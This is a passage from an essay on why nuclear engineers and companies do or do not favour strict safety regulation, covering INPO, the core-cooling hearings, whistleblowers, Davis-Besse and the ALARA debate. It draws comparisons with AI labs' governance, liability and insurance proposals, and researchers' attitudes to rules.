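A shared reputation does not always make companies police each other. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 Gulf of Mexico disaster, found that the oil industry had left its safety standards largely to the American Petroleum Institute. The institute was also the industry's chief lobbyist, and it regularly resisted stricter government rules because they might cost its members money. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's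 standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator". Between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both.

The commission thought that airlines and nuclear operators had improved mainly because neither the public nor the government would let them continue after many accidents. Passengers can refuse to fly, and an alarmed government can close reactors. Drivers keep buying petrol after an oil spill, so oil companies have had less to fear from each other's mistakes. (INPO also leaves lobbying to a separate body, the Nuclear Energy Institute.)

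### The start-ups of 2026

A new group of reactor companies offers a test of the shared-liability view. In 2025, the Energy Department chose ten companies for a pilot programme that aimed to have at least three test reactors running by 4 July 2026. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025) explains that the companies had to provide their own money and sites, and needed the department's approval but not an NRC licence. The wider industry is also moving fast, with five reactor designs achieving a self-sustaining chain reaction between June and early November 2026, according to POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026).

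If every nuclear company fears every other company's accident, we would expect the newcomers to join INPO quickly. In April 2026, Camacho counted nine companies in the pilot programme, of which only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics thought it "too early" to commit before the NRC had decided how it would oversee very small commercial reactors, and said that INPO's model raised questions for small designs. Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. None of the other eight appears to have announced joining since then.

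Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said more bluntly that the start-ups are trying to make money and will question anything that does not directly help them do so. He said they also have no experience of INPO improving a plant's reliability, so it can look to them like more red tape.

A small calculation shows why a newcomer might stay out even if its membership would benefit the industry. Let *p* be the amount by which membership cuts its yearly chance of a serious accident, *V* the most it can lose, and *m* the yearly cost of membership. Leaving aside any gain in reliability, the newcomer benefits from joining if

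*p* × *V* > *m*

If an accident would also cost each of *n* other companies an amount *R*, the industry as a whole benefits if

*p* × (*V* + *n* × *R*) > *m*

In an invented example, membership costs a start-up $1 million a year and cuts its annual chance of an accident by 1 in 10,000. The start-up is worth $500 million and cannot lose more than that, while an accident would cost 20 established companies $2 billion each. Joining is worth $50,000 a year to the start-up, far less than the fee, but $4.05 million a year to the industry as a whole. The established companies therefore have good reason to want the start-up to join, even though it has little reason to do so itself.

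An operating plant has another reason to pay the fee. If INPO's advice prevents one $10 million shutdown every ten years, it saves the plant an average of $1 million a year, which covers the fee. A company whose only reactor is a small test unit that sells no electricity saves very little this way.

The start-ups are also a weaker test than they appear, because they work with the same kind of hazard as the large plants but far less of it. In the Department of Energy's *Reactor Pilot Program Update*, the designs range from 200 watts of heat to 60 megawatts, compared with about 3,000 megawatts for a large power reactor. The shared premium applies only to reactors that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, which excludes the pilot reactors. Several of the companies may join INPO once they have a plant to run. Place told Camacho that INPO had confidentiality agreements with seven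 more reactor companies and was in early contact with another five.

Still, one bad accident at a small reactor could damage the whole industry's reputation, and Place spoke of a "risk to the entire industry" if the newcomers stay apart. The newcomers' hesitation suggests that a shared hazard is not enough to make companies police each other. Companies may also need to have experienced an accident like Three Mile Island, or at least to own an expensive plant that another accident could shut down.

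### Companies, engineers and the state

Shared liability mostly affects companies. An individual engineer owes no retrospective premium and does not attend the chief executives' meeting, but could still lose a job because of an accident elsewhere. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of a serious accident somewhere in the country, and such an accident would give an engineer a one-in-five chance of losing a job worth $300,000 more than the next best one. The engineer's expected loss is then $300 a year, similar to the few hundred dollars a year estimated in the previous section for the engineer's own radiation dose. Neither risk gives an engineer much selfish reason to campaign for a rule.

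Executives can pass the pressure down to engineers by promoting people who find faults and funding the repairs. An engineer may come to share the company's outlook, or may follow a professional code unrelated to the company's losses. But an engineer who works carefully because the chief executive fears a bad rating may not have formed an opinion about government regulation.

The view also explains self-policing better than it explains support for strict regulation. INPO cannot pass binding law, and its members may like it partly because it is not the government. A commenter on Devanney's essay, apparently a former plant employee, disliked INPO's inspections at least as much as the NRC's special ones, yet wrote, "We would bend over backwards to please INPO, but we would fight the NRC".

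Self-policing can become an argument for weaker government oversight. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has justified plans for fewer plant inspections by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. Devanney argues that the NRC could disappear tomorrow without any harm to plant operations. But Bill Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, wanted any oil industry version of INPO to supplement strong federal regulation.

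Shared liability does give established companies one reason to want a binding rule, because a law could make newcomers join INPO and INPO itself cannot. However, Place talked about inviting the start-ups to help shape INPO's work, not about requiring them to join. If the large companies did ask Congress to make membership compulsory, it would be hard to tell whether they were acting out of caution or self-interest. Devanney thinks the big utilities control INPO in practice and do not want to welcome new competitors, who would find its requirements more of a burden than the utilities do.

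### What AI companies have in common

AI's closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that every major frontier lab except xAI belonged to it in April 2026. The Forum coordinates risk management among its members, but it has no legal powers, membership is voluntary, and no government supervises it.

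INPO membership is also voluntary, at least on paper. But INPO has inspectors who can walk through a rival's plant, insurers who act on its ratings, and a regulator that can close a plant if the industry's own pressure fails. The Forum has no known equivalent. A lab that ignored the Forum's advice would risk some embarrassment, but it would not face a closed meeting of chief executives or pay more for insurance.

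In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful about voluntary bodies. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and argue that industry groups can use the labs' expertise and resources to address new risks. They seem right about expertise, since the labs know more about their unreleased models than any outsider. But INPO's early trouble with some of its members suggests that companies find it easier to share knowledge than to accept another body's authority.

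Competition makes the same step harder for AI labs. In 1979, most American electric utilities were regional monopolies, so one utility could show another how to run a reactor better without losing customers to it. Frontier labs sell similar products to the same people. Thomas argues that a lab which spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs for the next model. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new releases because, it said, unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Thomas concludes that competition left the company "no choice". That is too generous, because Anthropic could have kept the guarantee, although doing so would have put it at a real disadvantage.

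Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposes to turn the Forum into a self-regulator under government supervision. The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, subject to approval by a federal agency. Congress would create a federal agency for AI and require every company above a certain size to join the Forum. The Forum would write safety rules, and the agency could reject or change them. For example, a rule could require a lab to complete further tests before releasing a model that scored above a set level on a test of biological risk. A lab that released the model without completing those tests could be fined or have the model suspended.

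This would remove the disadvantage of being careful, because every lab would have to meet the same standard. It would also solve the problem that INPO has with the start-ups. The danger is that a dozen or so rich companies would write lenient rules for themselves. Thomas answers that independent directors would sit on the board, and that an agency could watch a dozen labs more closely than financial regulators can watch thousands of brokers. This would work only if the agency were willing to overrule the labs, whose technical staff would know far more than its own.

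### Liability and insurance for AI

Other proposals would give labs a shared financial stake. Under one, called "shared residual liability", if a lab could not pay for all the damage it caused, the other labs would have to pay the rest. If an AI system caused $50 billion of damage and its developer could pay only $20 billion, four other labs might owe $7.5 billion each. Each lab would therefore have a strong reason to ask how the others test their models. Thomas concedes that such a scheme might slow the race between labs, but objects that the labs would end up regulating each other through private bargains, with no role for the public.

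Ordinary liability gives a lab much less reason to watch its rivals, and it may not make the lab careful about its own worst risks either. A lab expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between damage equal to everything it owns and damage a hundred times greater. Its loss is capped at *V*, the same limit that weakened the start-up's reason to join INPO.

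Insurers could in principle demand better precautions in advance. But the pool of private nuclear insurers offers only $500 million per site, while Thomas notes that a single airliner carries $750 million to $2 billion of cover. Insurers also need to know which precautions work. In cybersecurity, insurers have recently reduced their customers' losses, mostly by insisting on familiar measures such as prompt software updates. Nuclear insurers can use INPO's ratings, which come from people who have run reactors. AI insurers would have no such ratings unless somebody first set up an inspection body.

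Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, suggest that AI developers should keep detailed records of how they manage risk and that a federal body should certify them. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. They also present the Price-Anderson Act as evidence that capping liability can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. The Act is weak evidence for this because operators of large reactors must carry the insurance and join the shared premium scheme to keep their licences. A cap by itself reduces what a careless company can lose, so any pressure for safety would have to come from the conditions attached to the cap.

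A proposal for "private governance", which Thomas describes and criticises, comes closest to making AI companies hostages of each other. The government would certify several private bodies, and companies that joined one would gain protection from lawsuits. If one member's failure caused the body to lose its certificate, all its members would lose their protection. Careful companies would therefore avoid lax bodies and press to expel reckless members. But the plan allows small bodies for specialised uses of AI, and a company in a body with only two or three members would have few peers to answer to. California's SB 813, a bill still pending in April 2026, would also have offered legal benefits to companies that passed outside checks, but without penalising the other members for one company's failure. Participation would be voluntary, so a lab in a hurry could decline.

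### Whether one lab's accident would cost the others

Without a scheme of this kind, other labs would lose money after an accident only if customers or governments turned against all of them. Customers might instead switch from the lab whose model caused the harm to a competitor, which a business could do within days, and the competitor would gain from the accident. Electricity customers in 1979 could not switch suppliers this way, and few people who feared one reactor were reassured that a different company ran the next one.

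Governments are the greater threat. A government could suspend all the most capable models after a disaster that killed many people, particularly if investigators found that other labs used similar training methods and could not rule out the same failure. The labs would be in the same position as the nuclear companies after Three Mile Island. But if businesses had come to depend on AI as drivers depend on petrol, a government might punish only the lab responsible and let the others keep running, as governments did with oil companies after many spills.

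A lab that expects one company's failure to shut down the whole industry has reason to want strict rules for its rivals before anything goes wrong, even if it considers its own models safe. It has much less reason to want such rules if it expects to win the failed company's customers instead.

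## The view that professional duty makes engineers favour strict rules

On the professional-duty view, safety engineers want strict rules because they learn during their training that public safety comes before the employer's wishes, and codes of ethics and licences hold them to that duty. Even an engineer who works in an office, with little to fear from radiation and only a small financial stake in another company's accident, would want strict rules. Engineers would also want the same rules for a plant on another continent that could never hurt them or put their jobs at risk.

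### What the codes require

The National Society of Professional Engineers begins its code of ethics with the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If a manager overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers life or property, the code requires the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. Engineers may not sign plans that fall short of engineering standards, and if the employer insists, they must notify the authorities and leave the project.

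The same code requires engineers to act as "faithful agents or trustees" of their employers and forbids them to reveal confidential information unless the law or the code allows it. Safety takes priority under the code, but an engineer still has to decide whether a worry is serious enough to report, usually before anyone can be sure and often while relying on the job for income.

The code does not require engineers to support government regulation. It encourages them to take part in civic affairs, but most of its clauses concern their own work. An engineer could follow every clause and still believe that the NRC regulates far too strictly.

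One good reason for a conscientious engineer to want binding rules is that they make it easier to object. The Online Ethics Center's *Commentary On Dissent About Nuclear Safety* discusses a teaching case about Alison, an engineer on a plant's safety review committee. The plant has to justify to the NRC why it should keep running. Under the "single-failure criterion", its engineers must assume that one important component has failed, in this case a heat exchanger, and show that the plant would still be safe. The committee has not worked out what would happen with only one heat exchanger left. The commentary advises Alison to speak up, partly because the NRC could easily miss the omission in a long document. The criterion lets her point to a missing calculation instead of reporting only a worry.

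The code applies to fewer engineers than its wording suggests. NSPE membership is voluntary. American states license professional engineers and can discipline them, but most engineers at manufacturers and utilities don't need a licence.

### Licences and proof of safety

Reactor operators have to pass a written examination and an operating test to get their licences, and then have to keep training and passing further tests. The NRC can suspend or revoke a licence, so an operator who follows an unsafe order may lose their career.

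Licensing has not always guaranteed much expertise. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that high-school graduates with little more than a crash course in reactor basics could be in charge of the plant, and that the NRC did not require an engineer on the crew (Ford, 2022, *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?*).

Safety engineers may learn more about duty from licensing a plant than from any professional code. The owner has to prove the plant is safe before running it, so someone must spend years looking for ways it might not be. Guerra and Khlaaf's 2025 report on nuclear regulation describes the purpose of licensing as understanding the plant's safety, exploring the trade-offs between designs, and communicating why the plant is safe.

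The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, gave engineers a way to put numbers on this work. They estimate the chance that the core is damaged, then the chance that radioactive material escapes from the containment building, then the illness and death that would follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation, emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment building leaks in one core melt out of ten. The yearly chance of a large release is

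1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million

If nobody has tested the emergency cooling at full scale and it would really fail half the time, the chance becomes 1 in 200,000, fifty times higher. Someone who does these calculations for a living can see how much depends on a single untested number. In the early 1970s, the doubtful number was the failure rate of the emergency cooling.

### The core cooling hearings

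A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel overheats. When the metal tubes around the fuel get hot enough, they react with steam, which releases more heat and makes the tubes brittle.

In small-scale tests in Idaho, about 90 percent of the emergency water bypassed the simulated core and ran out through the broken pipe. The test rig was arguably a poor model of a power reactor, but the result reduced confidence that the real systems would work. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to settle the matter quickly and quietly. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, and after these drew objections, it agreed to a public hearing.

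Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, list the participants in the AEC's hearings on these systems. The AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers and eighteen utilities faced a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with the Union of Concerned Scientists as its technical arm. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. Ford and Kendall worked for the challengers, but the NRC's official history also describes the hearings as damaging to the AEC. The hearings took up 135 days over a year and a half, filled more than 22,000 pages, and revealed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the criteria for the cooling systems.

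Morris Rosen, a member of the agency's staff, doubted that computer codes could predict what would happen after a large pipe broke, according to minutes in the NRC's archive. Other sceptics worked at national laboratories that depended on AEC funding. They risked their standing and their research budgets by contradicting the agency in public, although this was a smaller step than resigning.

The AEC's outside safety advisers interpreted their duty differently. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards insisted that its advice should reach the public only in written consensus reports. This protected the committee's authority but kept individual members' doubts out of the hearing. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) argue instead that scientists should take their concerns to the public.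 They studied several disputes over technology, including reactor safety, and found that officials had ignored or misrepresented much of the most important technical advice, and that scientists had more influence when they spoke publicly.

The dissenters won a modest victory. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), three of the four interim criteria survived with changed wording, and a federal court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or limit twenty plants over the alleged weakness of the interim criteria. The final rule did lower the maximum temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. (The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) now proposes to end mandatory hearings on new reactor licences, though the core cooling dispute came out in a different kind of hearing, about a general rule.)

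The Federation of American Scientists (1975) reported that many reactor designers considered the criteria too conservative. These designers had much the same education as the dissenters and presumably did not want to harm the public either.

A dispute over radiation at about the same time divided the professionals in a similar way. In 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, said that 17,000 more Americans would develop cancer each year if everyone received the permitted public dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought this was far too high, partly because the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. The AEC nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut the permissible releases from plants by a factor of about 100. According to the NRC's history, radiation protection professionals joined the industry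 in protesting the proposal.

Those professionals' job was to protect people from radiation, and they objected to a stricter rule because they thought the danger was too small to justify it. An engineer can't work out how dangerous something is from a duty to protect the public, so two conscientious people can disagree about whether a regulation is justified.

### Engineers who resigned

On 2 February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned from responsible positions in General Electric's nuclear division and told journalists that the country's nuclear plants were unsafe. They then testified before Congress. Bridenbaugh had worked on the containment design that General Electric supplied for some of the reactors at Fukushima, and had come to doubt that it would withstand a severe accident. The three engineers drew new attention in 2011, when reactors there melted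 down.

Robert Pollard, a safety engineer at the NRC, resigned the same month. Time's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that he called the Indian Point plants north of New York City "an accident waiting to happen". Charles Luce, chairman of the utility that had built them, answered that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. That was weak evidence of safety, because serious accidents are so rare that even a badly designed plant would probably run that long without one.

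All four gave up secure jobs, and none had much to fear from radiation at work. This fits the duty view far better than the danger view. But the three from General Electric wanted more than strict regulation. They campaigned for a California ballot measure to severely restrict nuclear power, but voters rejected it that June. Believing that nuclear power is too dangerous to use is different from believing that good rules can make it safe.

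Their resignations also led to new careers. Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh founded a consulting firm that advised state governments and the makers of *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film about a reactor accident. Pollard was the Union of Concerned Scientists' main voice on nuclear safety for nearly 20 years, according to *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety* (Lochbaum, 2014). The four could hardly have counted on these careers when they resigned, so the prospect of them is unlikely to have been their main motive.

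Four people are too few to represent a profession of many thousands. Those who stayed and complained internally are harder to count, and they often achieved little. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC official with a doctorate in physics, wrote many memos about how little anyone knew about the safety of the large new reactors. According to Ford, the officials who received them, often lawyers and political appointees, filed them away. Thomas Murley, who later directed reactor regulation at the NRC, had staff draft rules in the early 1990s to keep new plants away from cities. European regulators objected because the rules could have raised doubts about the safety of their existing plants. Murley told Ford that the NRC's chairman then "advised me very quietly to drop it", and the agency never adopted the rules.

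### Protection for dissenters

Today an NRC employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel uninvolved in the decision reviews the objection and reports to a senior manager, whose ruling the employee can appeal. In 2013, Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should close until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected the argument and the plant kept running. Peck got a formal review and an answer, which is more than Hanauer's memos usually received, but the agency still makes the final decision under this procedure.

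Congress gave nuclear whistleblowers legal protection in 1978, two years after the resignations. Workers who believe an employer punished them for raising a safety concern can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. They need to show that raising the concern contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A worker who wins can get the job back, lost pay and damages. The NRC can separately penalise the company.

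This makes it easier for an engineer to do the right thing, but a case can still take years, and colleagues may not forgive the person who brought it. The law also suggests that Congress did not expect a sense of duty alone to be enough.

### Davis-Besse

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten a grapefruit-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The acid came from cooling water that had been leaking through a cracked nozzle. The water contains boron, which helps control the reactor. Ford writes that the corrosion came within a quarter of an inch of causing a major accident. The plant closed for about two years, and its owner paid what was then the largest fine in the history of nuclear regulation.

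Nobody had seen the hole, and Ford calls the corrosion "undetected", but staff had known for years that boric acid was collecting on the lid. During refuelling in 2000, they photographed rust-coloured deposits there and restarted the reactor without removing all of them. In 2001, the NRC asked owners of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. The owner of Davis-Besse argued for more time, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February, even though its staff had drafted an order to shut it down. Federal juries later convicted two of the plant's former engineers of concealing information from the NRC.

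These people had the training, procedures and legal protection that are supposed to help people act on their duty. They still did not clean and inspect the lid properly, because that would have meant a longer outage. An engineer who takes public safety seriously could reasonably conclude that colleagues need outside inspectors, because even well-trained people get used to a warning sign that has never yet caused an accident. But the outside inspectors gave way too, so the case supports rules that a regulator is willing to enforce more than rules in general.

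### Two safety engineers on AI

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on both nuclear and AI systems, accuses AI companies of invoking nuclear danger while resisting nuclear-style rules. In her 2023 TIME article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, she pointed out that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for a federal agency to license powerful AI models. But he had also described the European Union's AI Act as "over-regulating" and said that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply.

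A company could hold these two positions consistently if it sincerely believed that today's models are safe and that later ones may not be. That belief is convenient, though, because it lets the company accept future rules while resisting those that would cost it money now.

Khlaaf's main argument comes from safety engineering. Nuclear regulators examine the fuel, hardware, software and even the concrete separately, because small failures can combine into a disaster. A minor timing bug in software led to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. Khlaaf therefore thinks that companies unable to prevent discrimination or disinformation by current models have no technical basis for promising to control larger risks. In the same essay, from October 2023, Khlaaf dismissed the risk of extinction from AI as hypothetical. That judgement was about models such as ChatGPT, and the argument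 about small failures does not depend on it.

Khlaaf also rejected Altman's licensing proposal, arguing that AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, so a general licence would be far too broad and would leave basic tools to a privileged few. For high-risk uses of AI, Khlaaf would instead apply the methods that nuclear engineers already use for software and data. People who support nuclear-style rules can therefore mean different things, even when they know the nuclear rules well.

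In their 2025 report, the engineers Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI is now weakening nuclear regulation. AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf say this demand has put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and the ALARA rule, even though neither has a well-tested replacement.

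They also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents, because even a tiny mistake could have serious consequences and because engineers come to understand a plant by working out the argument for its safety themselves. They conclude that AI cannot help achieve the aims of licensing. This goes further than their reasoning supports, since an engineer who checks a draft line by line might learn the plant just as well, though one under pressure to finish quickly probably would not.

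### Who becomes a safety engineer

Guerra and Khlaaf defend rules that mostly protect other people, as the duty view predicts. But both have built careers in assessing safety, and their views could have another origin. People who are already cautious may be more likely to choose safety jobs. Safety engineers may also favour strict rules because they earn a living writing and checking the analyses that regulators require.

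A single survey of working engineers could not separate these explanations, but a study that followed the same people over time could. In an invented example, 80 percent of safety engineers and 50 percent of design engineers support a strict rule, a gap of 30 percentage points, and the researchers had also questioned both groups as first-year students and again at graduation.

| When the researchers asked | Future safety engineers | Future design engineers | Gap |
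|---|---|---|---|
| First year of university | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Graduation | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Ten years into the job | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

Half of the final gap existed before training began, so it must come from who chose the career. Training may explain another 5 points. The last 10 points appeared once the safety engineers were working, when they read accident reports and also started to earn money from the rules.

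Studying engineers who change jobs could help separate those two influences. An engineer who moves from a safety department to a reactor start-up still remembers the accident reports but no longer earns a living from the rule. If support drops soon after the move, self-interest is the more likely explanation, though loyalty to the new employer could have the same effect. Researchers could also ask engineers which of two equally protective rules they prefer, one requiring a thicker wall and the other a thousand pages of analysis, since duty gives them no reason to prefer the second.

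The resignations of 1976 are evidence against the career-interest explanation, at least for those four people, but they fit the other two explanations equally well. An engineer who leaves a good job over a safety problem may have learned a sense of duty from the profession or had one since childhood.

If training makes engineers cautious, universities and labs could teach AI researchers to think the same way. If instead cautious people choose safety work, new courses would change little, and a lab would do better to hire more of those people and give them authority. And if professionals support strict rules because the rules are already in place, AI regulation would gain their support only after governments had adopted it.

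### What AI has instead

AI researchers don't need a licence to practise. The council that writes America's engineering examinations stopped offering its software engineering exam in 2019 because too few people took it. Under the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, members should treat the public good as the primary consideration and report signs of danger. The society can expel members who break the code, but they can still work at an AI lab. An AI researcher in Alison's position may also have no binding technical standard to cite, only the company's own safety policy.

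AI companies' procedures for dissent are recent. OpenAI published a policy on how its employees can raise concerns in 2024, and Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible breaches of its safety policy. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, protects some frontier lab employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Congress had protected nuclear workers 47 years earlier. Some AI researchers have resigned in protest, as the General Electric engineers did.

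*Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) offers an early look at how researchers thought about such duties. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 people, about half in AI and half in biotechnology, for 30 to 80 minutes each. Most worked in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field. The journal received the paper in January 2021, so the interviews took place well before ChatGPT made AI risk a public issue.

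The interviewers were struck most by an "engineering mindset", a strong curiosity about how things work that left little room for policy. One AI researcher was happiest "just focusing on understanding and building stuff", and said that computer scientists knew somebody would have to build institutions to control their inventions but thought of this as someone else's job. Another found policy both boring and distressing, and would rather have lived in a world where it could be ignored. The NSPE's code requires an engineer who sees a danger to act on it, whereas Nathan and Hyams's interviewees tended to treat an interest in governance as a matter of taste.

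One interviewee said that most people working to advance AI capabilities would "largely be against any form of governance of their research", but Nathan and Hyams did not measure how common this attitude was. Many of their interviewees had detailed ideas about policy and considered themselves exceptions. Researchers may have cared more about governance than they admitted to one another, or those who cared may have been more willing to give an interview. Nathan and Hyams caution against assuming either.

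The biotechnology interviews suggest that working in a research field does not by itself make people hostile to rules. A leading biologist complained, "we can't get anyone else to govern us". The biologist had overcome opposition while helping to set up a voluntary body through which companies screen orders for dangerous DNA, but said that some colleagues did not want anyone to govern them.

The closest counterparts to capabilities researchers in nuclear engineering are reactor designers, many of whom thought the core cooling rules were too strict. So even if the remark about capabilities researchers was accurate, it does not show that AI researchers lack a sense of duty that nuclear engineers have.

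## The view that nuclear professionals often want looser rules

Like the reactor designers who thought the core cooling criteria too strict in the 1970s, many engineers and radiation specialists still believe that nuclear rules force companies to spend heavily on dangers too small to measure. They complain most about ALARA, the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limit. If the people who know reactors best want looser rules, the argument from danger fails because its first claim, that nuclear engineers favour strict regulation, is false.

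### The case against ALARA

In *Risks of Exposure to Low-Level Ionizing Radiation* (2022), the American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, makes the usual complaint that plants often try to minimise radiation doses. The society supports weighing the cost of each dose reduction against its benefit instead.

An invented example shows the difference. A designer can add layers of shielding around a pipe. Without them, the maintenance crew would receive 10 person-rem a year for 30 years. Each layer costs $100,000 and halves the crew's dose. The table values each person-rem at the NRC's figure of $5,200.

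| Layer | Yearly dose with this layer (person-rem) | Dose it saves over 30 years (person-rem) | Value of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 150 | $780,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 75 | $390,000 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 37.5 | $195,000 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 18.8 | $97,500 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 9.4 | $48,750 |

A designer who balances cost against benefit stops after the third layer, while one who wants the lowest possible dose keeps adding more. Designers are strongly tempted to add more because an inspector may question a missing layer but is unlikely to complain about an extra one. In *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*, Camacho (2026) reports that the industry is full of anecdotes about companies having to redo plans that already met the dose limits.

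The sceptics can also point out that little radiation dose is left to remove. American reactor workers received about 5,000 person-rem in 2024. At 0.00058 cancer deaths per rem, the estimate behind the NRC's figure, that dose would eventually cause about three deaths. Removing all of it would be worth $26 million a year at the NRC's figure, or $277,000 per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that much in about seven hours.

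Some precautions create dangers of their own. A respirator keeps radioactive dust out of the lungs, but it also makes a worker slower, hotter and less able to see. Judi Greenwald, who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that favours nuclear power, wrote on its blog that respirators make sense at high doses but may not be worth the heat stress at low ones. Steven Biegalski, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, blames ALARA for much larger harms after the Fukushima accident, when some frail patients died after a rushed evacuation took them away from the care they needed. This is a serious criticism of how governments respond to radiation, but deciding whether to evacuate people in an emergency is different from deciding how much shielding to put around a pipe.

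### The Idaho report

The fullest official case for dropping ALARA is Idaho National Laboratory's July 2025 report, *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (Wagner, Kanter and colleagues, 2025). It recommended keeping the limit of 5 rem a year for workers and abolishing every ALARA requirement below it. It also proposed raising the limit for the public from 0.1 to 0.5 rem a year, and considering a 10-rem limit for workers later. Five of the six authors are certified health physicists, who specialize in radiation protection and have passed a professional exam. The Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, paid for the work.

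Wagner and colleagues argue that studies have generally not found statistically significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. They add that cells can repair some of the damage, and that people in parts of India and Iran with high natural radiation show no conclusive increase in cancer. They think that with looser rules, companies could save millions of dollars and pay more attention to larger risks.

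Their reading of the evidence is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, a study of nuclear workers in three countries, which found a higher rate of cancer deaths even when researchers looked only at accumulated doses below about 10 rem. The Health Physics Society's *Radiation Risk in Perspective* (2019), which Wagner and colleagues cite, puts the threshold for detecting effects at about 10 rem from all sources combined. The proposed limits go further than this evidence, because weak evidence of harm from 10 rem over a lifetime does not show that 10 rem every year is safe. Even a worker who received 5 rem every year would pass the 10 rem total in two years.

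Hardly anyone gets near the limit. Wagner and colleagues report that only 22 percent of the people monitored at Energy Department sites in 2023 had a measurable dose, and that their doses averaged 0.05 rem. They attribute such low doses to ALARA, but think it has become far more restrictive than safety requires. But Emily Caffrey, who directs the health physics programme at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Camacho that most monitored workers receive a tiny fraction of the limit because ALARA is "working as designed".

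Both could be right. If each of today's 94 reactors exposed its workers to as much radiation as the average reactor did in 1983, the total would be about 71,000 person-rem a year, enough to cause around 41 deaths. ALARA may have been well worth its cost when doses were that high, even if further reductions no longer are. But better equipment and shorter outages also lowered doses, so nobody knows how far they would rise without the rule.

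### What the surveys asked

Camacho also reported a survey in which only 3 percent of radiation protection experts thought the linear no-threshold model was accurate. The model assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Energy Central's *NRC considers eliminating half-century-old radiation standard*, a summary for people in the power industry, called the number "the kicker" and followed it with the critics' view that ALARA had cost billions for negligible benefit.

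Camacho's article next reports that 73 percent of the experts considered the evidence about low doses inconclusive, but the summary left this out. At most 24 percent can therefore have preferred another model. A specialist who doubts that the line is exactly straight may still think regulators should use it until somebody finds a better one.

Camacho's article links to its source, a *Health Physics* paper titled *Stakeholder support for regulatory harmonization*, but gives neither the wording of the question nor the number of people who answered. Both matter because "Is this model accurate?" and "Is this model suitable for setting limits?" would probably get very different answers, and we could learn much less from a few dozen volunteers than from a large random sample.

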